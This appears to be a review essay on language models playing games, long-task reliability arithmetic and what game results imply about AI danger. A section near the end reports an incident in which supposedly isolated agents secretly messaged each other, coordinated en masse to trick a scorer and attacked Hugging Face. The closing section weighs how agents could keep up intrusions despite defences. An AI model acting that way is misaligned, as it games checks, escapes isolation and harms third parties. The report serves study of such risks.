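*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* reports a harder test, in which the researchers used PPO to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 4B on NetHack. The models chose actions without writing any reasoning first, and their reward was the change in the game's score. As in the untrained comparison, they had primitive actions, CodeHack's coded skills, or both. These are the averages for the two models:

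| Allowed actions | Deepest level, before and after | Progression score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions | 1.1 → 1.5 | 0.2% → 1.7% |
| Both | 1.6 → 4.9 | 0.9% → 3.5% |
| Skills only | 2.5 → 5.2 | 1.5% → 3.9% |

With skills, the gain in depth was 7.2 times the gain with primitive actions alone, and with both skills and primitive actions it was 8.6 times. On the progression score, the gain with skills was only about 1.5 times as large. That score also counts experience levels, so the models with primitive actions had presumably learned to fight monsters near the entrance but not to find their way down. The comparison also favours skills because one skill can carry out many game commands. Each model made the same number of decisions in training, so the models with skills saw more of the game.

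The best agent, a very small Qwen model, first learned to copy 1,024 games played by a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, and then practised with reinforcement learning. It reached level 5.9 on average, with a progression score of 5.25%. GPT-5 had scored 4.64% with the same skills but no training, so training made the small model perform about as well as a much larger one. It was still far from winning the game, which has more than 50 levels.

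These models had far less practice than specialised players. In each round of training, every processor collected 32 stretches of play, each 16 decisions long. Over 264 updates, that comes to at most about 135,000 decisions per processor, compared with 40 billion steps for the best trained network in NetHack. The experiment therefore can't show how well a language model would play with equal practice.

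### Letting a small network explore first

One way to reduce the cost is to let something cheaper do the exploring. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, introduced a method called SCOUT, which has three stages:

1. A "scout", a network of roughly 10,000 parameters, learns the game through RL on an ordinary processor.
2. Software turns the scout's games into text, with the space for reasoning left blank, and the language model learns to copy the moves.
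3. The language model plays the game itself, now with written reasoning, and improves through RL.

The researchers tested SCOUT on six kinds of task, including Sokoban, small Sudoku puzzles, the number game 2048, and a 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube scrambled with up to three turns. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B, with the scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparison. A perfect score is 1.

| | All tasks | Cube, three turns | Sudoku |
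|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, RL alone | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Qwen, after copying the scout | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Qwen, after copying and RL | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Better scout | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.97 |

RL alone helped little on the cube and Sudoku, probably because a model that almost never solves a puzzle gets almost no reward to learn from. Copying was enough for the cube, but Sudoku needed copying followed by RL.

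The language model did more than memorise its teacher's moves. When the researchers stopped training the scout after a tenth of the usual time, it solved 34% of the cubes and 55% of the Sudokus, while the language model that learned from it solved 60% and 98%. On the hardest cube task, the full method took 9.6 hours of graphics-processor time, compared with 24 for RL alone.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the computation that exploration takes holds language models back in unfamiliar games more than their reasoning does. The results support this for short puzzles, but less clearly for longer games. Making the 2048 tile takes more than 800 moves, and neither the scouts nor the trained models got past 1,024. SCOUT also depends on a small network that can already play reasonably well, and no small network gets far in NetHack.

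A language model can also help a small network explore. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) first tested how well models explored without further training. In a 5 × 5 grid, GPT-4 found a reward almost every time when given its location. When the location was hidden, it succeeded in 70% to 84% of attempts, depending on the prompt, and often returned to squares it had already checked. An RL agent with a memory eventually solved the hidden-reward version.

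The researchers also compared GPT-4o with Rainbow, an RL agent, on seven Atari games. In *Freeway*, where the player crosses a busy road, GPT-4o scored 21 points. Rainbow scored 8 after 250,000 steps of training and 32 after 2.5 million. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, GPT-4o recognised that it needed a key but couldn't time its jumps and scored nothing.

In the hybrid version, GPT-4o occasionally took control from a network that was learning through PPO, moved the player somewhere promising and handed control back. The network learned *Freeway* faster this way than with PPO alone or with a standard exploration bonus. But Sasso and colleagues tested the hybrid only in *Freeway*, which they chose as a best case because GPT-4o's plan was known to be right and mostly consisted of moving up the screen. The hybrid would probably have helped much less in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where GPT-4o couldn't carry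 out its plan.

### Moving to a different harness

A model that has learned a game should still play well when the harness presents the game differently. Researchers tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must work out what they hold from a limited number of hints.

*Playing with Fire*, a study presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, used three harnesses for the card game Hanabi that revealed different amounts about the state of the game. A 4-billion-parameter model improved greatly on the information-rich harnesses it trained with, but the improvement did not carry over to a harness it had not trained with, which required basic knowledge of the game. Further training on one harness could make it worse on another. A 120-billion-parameter model, which started with better knowledge of Hanabi, improved on all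 the harnesses it had not trained with.

The researchers concluded that transfer depends on how well a model knows the game before RL begins. That seems plausible, but the two models differed in size as well as in knowledge of Hanabi, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and prior knowledge. If the researchers had tested the small model only on familiar harnesses, its gains would have looked like general skill at Hanabi.

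Specialised agents have a similar weakness. According to *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, earlier RL agents for Hanabi learned only one version of the game, such as the two-player version, and cooperated badly with unfamiliar partners. The paper recasts the game as text, partly because language tends to help agents transfer what they learn.

### One agent trained on many games

Training on many games should make it harder for a model to rely on the quirks of any one game. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, December 2025) describes an agent that plays three-dimensional games from the screen, using a keyboard and mouse. The team started with Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, and trained it mainly on recordings of people playing, along with ordinary non-game data. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check.

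Without this training, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the tasks that software could score, and the larger Gemini Pro completed only 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. Training helped much more than using a larger model, and brought the agent close to experienced human players on the games it had practised.

The agent also did better than its predecessor in two games it had not been trained on, the Viking survival game *ASKA* and *Minecraft*. In *Minecraft*, it succeeded in 26 of 50 kinds of task. People new to these games also struggled, completing about 32% of a sample of tasks in *ASKA* and 19% in *Minecraft* on their first attempts. However, they learned so quickly that the researchers no longer considered them beginners after two or three tasks.

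SIMA 2 could also learn a new game, but it needed more training. The team had it practise a set of tasks in *ASKA* while Gemini scored its attempts. It succeeded on fewer than a quarter of the tasks at first and on all of them after several rounds, when its average score was higher than that of experienced players. A Gemini model is not an ideal judge of a Gemini-based agent, although the team had adjusted its scoring to match human preferences.

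The training weakened some of the model's other abilities. Compared with the original Gemini model, its scores fell by 8.4% on a coding test, 15.4% on competition mathematics and 19.5% on difficult science questions. A loss of almost a fifth is substantial, though the SIMA Team calls the regression minor.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, trained an agent on more than 20,000 hours of recorded play. *Game-TARS* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) reported that the agent succeeded at *Minecraft* tasks about twice as often as the previous best. The agent also outperformed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet in tests based on shooting games, and came close to the performance of new human players in browser games it had not trained on.

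Learning from recordings is difficult because over 90% of the recorded actions repeated the one before, such as holding down a key to walk. A model can predict most actions by copying the previous one, without learning when to switch to a different one. The researchers therefore halved the training weight with each repetition, so the fourth identical action in a row counted for an eighth as much as the first.

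### Whether game training improves other reasoning

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, trained Qwen 3.5 4B on 100 small games drawn with text characters. On new levels of the same games, its average result rose from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1. They also trained copies of the model on 100 mathematics problems and 100 coding problems, and gave all of them 3,100 puzzles from a collection called Reasoning Gym:

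| Training | Reasoning Gym accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04% |
| Code | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

The improvement over the untrained model is large enough to take seriously, but the lead over mathematics training is small. The researchers put that lead at 0.38 to 2.02 points, a range that accounts for chance in the choice of puzzles but not for variation between training runs. Reasoning Gym also includes games, which were one of the categories where the game-trained model did best. Results on harder mathematics and real software problems were inconclusive.

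Other studies also found benefits outside the games. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Hanabi games with a score for every move. The model improved by 11% on a group guessing game and 6.4% on questions about the order of events. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model improved at difficult mathematics after further training on logic puzzles alone.

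What a model learns from games may depend on what it is rewarded for. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that a model rewarded only for winning tends to learn tricks specific to the game. Its method gives more weight to games with reasoning that could be useful elsewhere. A small model trained this way on three text games improved at mathematics, general reasoning and coding.

The Hanabi study at ICML found that training can help with later learning even when the skill itself doesn't transfer. Researchers trained the small model on 10,000 exercises in working out what players could know about hidden cards, then gave it difficult logic problems unrelated to Hanabi, with eight attempts at each. The share it solved at least once rose from 15% to 37%, and then to 61% after more practice at Hanabi. But its skill at keeping track of the cards didn't carry over directly from one harness to another.

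### Missing practice or missing capacity

Lack of practice explains a good part of the gap in short games. With no increase in size, Qwen2.5-3B learned to solve puzzles it had previously failed, and Flash-Lite went from almost complete failure to nearly human performance. Both models must therefore have been large enough to represent good play.

But the models were poor at getting useful practice on their own. They gained most when a scout's games, recordings of people or hand-written skills showed them what successful play looked like. This fits the bandit task, where the models kept pressing familiar buttons and learned the better strategy most easily by copying it.

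A model's existing ability also affects how much it gains from practice. With RL alone, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 0.00 to 0.06 in Sudoku, while the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 0.08 to 0.74. The larger model solved a few puzzles from the start, so it had some successes to learn from. The effects of practice and capacity are therefore hard to separate, and a small model's failure to learn a game is weak evidence of what a much stronger model could learn.

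None of these experiments settles the question for long games. The NetHack training was brief, and the models got only about six levels down. SIMA 2's tasks were short, some with a time limit of three seconds. Its developers say it has a short memory and still struggles with very long tasks.

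## What game play says about pursuing goals over long tasks

An agent can pursue its goal consistently throughout a long game and still lose. When a game takes thousands of steps, even a tiny chance of a serious mistake on each step may be enough to prevent a win. Before treating a poor result as a sign that an agent struggles to pursue goals over long tasks, it helps to estimate how often ordinary mistakes alone would make it lose.

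### When one mistake ends the game

Suppose an agent has the same chance *p* of a fatal error on every step, and that the errors are independent, so that one step going well or badly has no effect on the next. Its chance of surviving *n* steps is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

An agent has an even chance of surviving 10,000 steps if *p* is about 0.00007, or one fatal error in roughly 14,400 steps. An agent that avoids fatal errors on 99.9% of its steps would survive 10,000 steps in only about one of every 22,000 games.

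Small improvements in per-step reliability therefore matter a great deal. Raising the success rate on each step from 99.9% to 99.99% increases the number of steps an agent has an even chance of completing without a failure from about 690 to 6,900. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out that progress on short-task tests can seem to be slowing while the length of task a model can finish is growing fast.

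NetHack is close to this case because death deletes the saved game. GPT-6 Astra's winning game lasted 37,140 turns. At one fatal error per 1,000 turns, the chance of surviving that long is effectively zero. At one per 10,000 turns it is 2.4%, and at one per 34,000 it is about a third. Astra won one of its three games, which fits the last rate, but three games are too few to rule out many others. If a model's error rate fell steadily, its win rate would stay near zero for years and then rise quickly.

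Step size affects the chance of survival less than it affects the Pokémon step counts. If a harness packs ten commands into each step, *n* falls to a tenth and *p* rises about tenfold, so the chance of survival hardly changes. The agent also has to make progress, since staying on the safe top level brings it no closer to winning.

### When mistakes can be undone

In Pokémon, mistakes mostly cost time. Suppose a game needs *L* useful steps, the agent makes a mistake on a fraction *e* of them, and each mistake takes an average of *D* further steps to notice and put right. The whole game then takes about:

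*L*(1 + *eD*)

An agent that makes one mistake per 100 steps needs 20% more steps than a perfect player if *D* is 20, and 51 times as many if *D* is 5,000. The agent makes mistakes at the same rate in both cases, but in the second it takes far longer to find out that something is wrong.

Claude Opus 4.5 was much more like the second agent. It spent most of its run in two buildings, and in one of them the main obstacle was its false belief about items on the ground. The Pokémon record is therefore evidence that the model was weak at correcting errors, but it is poor evidence that the model lost track of its goal, since Opus 4.5 kept looking for the Card Key for weeks.

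Some mistakes fall between the two cases, because they end an attempt without ending the game. When Claude used the move Dig to escape from a cave, it had to start the cave again. If a cave takes *k* steps and the agent has a chance *g* of giving up on each one, the expected number of steps to get through is:

[1 − (1 − *g*)*ᵏ*] / [*g*(1 − *g*)*ᵏ*]

An agent that gives up once in 1,000 steps needs an average of about 1,700 steps to get through a 1,000-step cave, while one that gives up once in 200 steps needs about 30,000. Giving up five times as often makes the cave take 17 times as long, which may be why Dig was so harmful. Good notes make *k* smaller on the next attempt, as they did when Opus 4.7 solved the same boulder puzzles again.

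### Whether the risk stays the same

In practice, a model's mistakes aren't independent of each other. Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed for a long task, so they only had to carry out the plan. Accuracy on each step still fell as the task went on. This was partly because the context was long, but models also made more mistakes when the context contained their own earlier ones. Larger models had this problem too, though letting models reason before they answered reduced it. The Gemini Team's "context poisoning", in which a false statement in Gemini's notes kept misleading it, looks like a severe form of this problem.

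The risk of a fatal error can also seem to fall during a game when it doesn't. Imagine that half of all NetHack dungeons are easy for an agent, with a fatal error every 100,000 steps on average, and the other half are hard, with one every 2,000. The agent would survive 10,000 steps in 46% of its games and 20,000 steps in 41%. If every dungeon carried the same risk and 46% of games lasted 10,000 steps, only 21% would last 20,000. The agent seems to become safer as it plays because nearly all the games that last 10,000 steps are in easy dungeons.

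A recent dispute about software tasks concerns this problem. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) noticed that METR's data roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need for the task. If so, each model has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and a model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks about a seventieth as long as its half-life. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of smaller ones, where failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

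People seemed to do better. In METR's data, they succeeded at about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half and still more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. If the risk of failure were constant over time, their success rate at 12 hours would have been 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which doesn't follow from its own squaring rule.) People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, but Ord acknowledged that combining results from people of different ability would also produce this pattern.

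In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant-risk view after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is:

exp[−(*t*/*s*)*ᵏ*]

Here *s* sets the time scale. The risk stays constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people.

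Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, undermined that conclusion too, by proving that curves like these can't show whether the risk of failure falls within a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives the same curve even if the risk in each task is constant or rising. Repeated runs can get around this problem. If the risk is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed exactly as often as a single run of a two-hour task. If they both succeed more often than that, the risk is rising.

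On METR's older data, Zhao found evidence against a constant or falling risk of failure for all five of the strongest models. On the newer data, the same kind of comparison found it for three of five models, and a broader comparison that kept only tasks with measured human times found it for none of ten. The test also assumes that runs are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. Even where the test found evidence, the cause may be that mistakes build up during a task, or that difficulty for a model rises faster than the time people need would suggest.

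Zhao proposes to settle whether agents become less coherent as a task goes on by observing the same task at several lengths. Games suit this test because every death in NetHack has a turn number, and researchers can send an agent with no memory of earlier games into the same dungeon many times. Until someone runs the test, a falling success rate on longer tasks is weak evidence that agents lose coherence over time.

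### The case from unfamiliar games

NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises a much broader argument about games by Julian Togelius and several colleagues. RL agents master the exact game they practised but may fail if its colours change. Planning programs, such as those for chess, need a fast and accurate simulation, which most video games don't provide. Language models are trained on a great deal of text but have little experience of acting and seeing the result. When they do play a well-known game successfully, they often depend on a harness made for that game.

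A paper covered in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* (2026) proposes testing whether an AI system can win any of the 100 most popular games on Steam, an online shop for computer games, or on Apple's App Store. The system would have no earlier training on the games and no more practice than a person needs, perhaps tens of hours. According to the paper, a language model facing an unseen game meets "almost certain failure". Togelius says in NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* that all the models tested on an updated version of an older benchmark "absolutely suck".

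The most recent system in Popular Science's account is SIMA 2, from late 2025, and parts of the account are now out of date, especially the point about custom harnesses. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have since finished *FireRed* from screenshots, and GPT-6 Astra wrote its own harness for NetHack. These are famous games, though, and the argument was mainly about unfamiliar ones.

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest test of short, unfamiliar games. In March 2026, Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all of its games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%. By September, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. "Almost certain failure" still fairly describes how some models do in these games, but no longer the best ones. In September results listed by ARC Prize, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 35.00%, Grok 4.7 10.05% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 3.26%.

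Some of the rise may come from training aimed at this kind of puzzle. The Decoder raised this possibility about Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. Opus 5 was far ahead of Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3, but the two were statistically tied on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. There is no sign that Anthropic trained on the ARC-AGI-3 games themselves, but practice on similar puzzles would still make the score a poorer measure of how well a model handles a new kind of task.

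The evidence from longer and more varied games is closer to what Togelius and colleagues describe. *AI GameStore* (February 2026) reported that the best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most of its 100 games, and did especially badly on games that tested memory and planning. Fable 5 also made slow progress in the fan-made Pokémon game, and three strong models failed to improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers. All of these models are older than Astra. The sceptics' claim about learning a long game in tens of hours has therefore held up better than their claim about unseen games in general. However, nobody has published a result for the strongest current models on anything like the sceptics' test.

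Even if the claim is right, models aren't necessarily incoherent over long tasks. Poor visual perception and awkward interfaces explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because models lost their way in *TextQuests* even though they had a complete written record. The speed of the improvement is also evidence against a deep limitation. NYU Tandon's summary suggests that closing the gap would probably require entirely new architectures and ways of learning. That is harder to believe about short games after a rise from below 1% to 62.7% in six months.

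Another reply is that skill at games is only loosely related to other abilities, as Karten and colleagues found for Pokémon battles. If so, a model that plays badly may still be good at long projects elsewhere. But anyone who relies on this argument can't also treat Astra's NetHack win as evidence that the model would be a capable project manager.

### Long tasks in software and freelance work

Direct evidence from other long tasks is more useful than a correlation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR study that introduced time horizons, examined a sample of failed runs by GPT-4 and a newer model. GPT-4 tended to repeat whatever had failed, while the newer model was much better at changing its approach after a mistake. Agents still had trouble when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information without being pointed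 to it. The search for the Card Key had both difficulties, since nothing in the building shows players that they are getting closer.

Agents have since taken on far longer tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the model working for days on loosely defined engineering problems, directing hundreds or more copies of itself, and flagging results it can't reproduce. An agent that couldn't stay coherent at all would fail at such work within hours.

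The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It gives agents real freelance projects that clients paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the early history:

| Model | Share of projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best agent at release, October 2025 | 2.5% |
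| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The last three figures come from Anthropic. Better models and better harnesses both contributed, since the Center for AI Safety paired GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with stronger harnesses than before.

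A smaller improvement in ability could produce the increase from 2.5% to 41.3%, by the same arithmetic that applies to NetHack. Suppose that a project has 20 parts and that the client rejects it if any one of them is bad. An agent that completes 2.5% of projects then gets each part right about 83% of the time, and one that completes 41.3% gets each part right about 96% of the time. The failure rate on each part falls by a factor of about four, while the number of acceptable projects rises more than sixteenfold. Real projects don't divide so neatly, so these figures are only illustrative.

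Togelius and colleagues explain the evidence from software by treating programming as a kind of game, with clear rules, definite goals and quick feedback from tests. They think models play it well because developers have trained them on it so heavily. The recovery formula supports their view. A failing test can reveal a mistake within a few steps, and a programmer's tools can restore the previous version, so *D* stays small and an agent could make many mistakes and still finish. The same agent could be lost for months in the Cinnabar Mansion, where nothing identifies a false note. Ord adds that METR's tasks could all be scored automatically, involved no other agents and put little limit on resources, which makes them tidier than most real work.

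Freelance projects are harder to explain away like this, because the agent's work must meet the standard of a professional's finished work, not just pass automatic tests. The sceptics can fairly reply that Fable 5.2 still falls short on 58.7% of them. They can also say that a project may be complex without being long, and that the completion rate doesn't show how many steps the agent took or whether it recovered from serious mistakes.

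### The agents that organised themselves

An incident in July 2026 gives a more direct view of agents pursuing a goal for days, which nobody had asked them to do. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of security exercises that require an agent to break into a program through a particular flaw. Some of the exercises were accidentally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave one another messages, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Their main aim was to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

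The effort was quite organised. An early agent handed its findings to a second agent that had the same exercise and a larger budget. The second agent divided the work into several lines of research and, while it was active, sent out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The agents that received them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had worked on something that traced back to the second agent. The agents also developed conventions for claiming jobs and telling others to stop, but they still duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict.

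METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. The message board served much the same purpose as notes do for a model playing Pokémon. A reset could return an agent to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board, and new arrivals could read what others had learned. This let many agents with limited memories keep up one project, which is different from one agent staying coherent over thousands of steps.

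The agents were much worse at checking whether the project made sense. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers the exercises asked for. They then convinced themselves from the paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also examine how they had obtained those answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the shortcut would have worked from the beginning. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round this nonexistent check, and by 13 July they had found no general way past it. Opus 4.5, a single agent, spent weeks among the unopened doors of Silph Co. for a similar reason.

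METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction, and it had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the transcripts. The incident is also a poor test of whether models that play games badly can be coherent on other tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished *FireRed* by the end of that month. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model known for its persistence, which METR could not test separately.

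### Whether danger requires general coherence

The argument from games depends on the assumption that an AI system must be able to pursue goals coherently before it can be dangerous by itself. That may be true, but the system needs coherence only in the activity that does the damage. The sceptics' best explanation for success in software is that developers have trained models intensively on tasks with quick feedback, and this applies to breaking into computers as well. A model could be hopeless at a new adventure game and still keep up an attack on a computer network, so a low game score offers little reassurance about that kind of harm.

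Game results are more informative about plans that would take a system outside the areas it has practised. Someone trying to gain influence in an unfamiliar institution, for example, gets slow and ambiguous feedback, and may act on a wrong idea for months before anything contradicts it. Fable 5's difficulty in working out how the parts of an unfamiliar island connected seems relevant, though the comparison is imperfect, partly because a model in an institution could ask people for help.

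It also matters whether a mistake is final. An intruder who can try again after every failure is like a Pokémon player, and persistence may be enough. If defenders shut everything down at the first detection, the intruder is more like a NetHack player and needs a very low error rate. Security measures can therefore hinder an agent without making it less capable, by making recoverable mistakes final.

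Large numbers of agents weaken that protection. If a single agent has a 1% chance of getting through a long task without a fatal error, the chance that at least one of 700 independent agents succeeds is 99.9%. But the agents in July weren't independent, so a shared false belief could make all 700 fail. They shared a message board and mostly the same underlying model, and they made the same mistake about the scorer.

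The group also never faced sustained resistance. Its activity fell sharply on 12 July, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, including those of every attack coordinator METR had identified. METR doesn't know why the runs ended.
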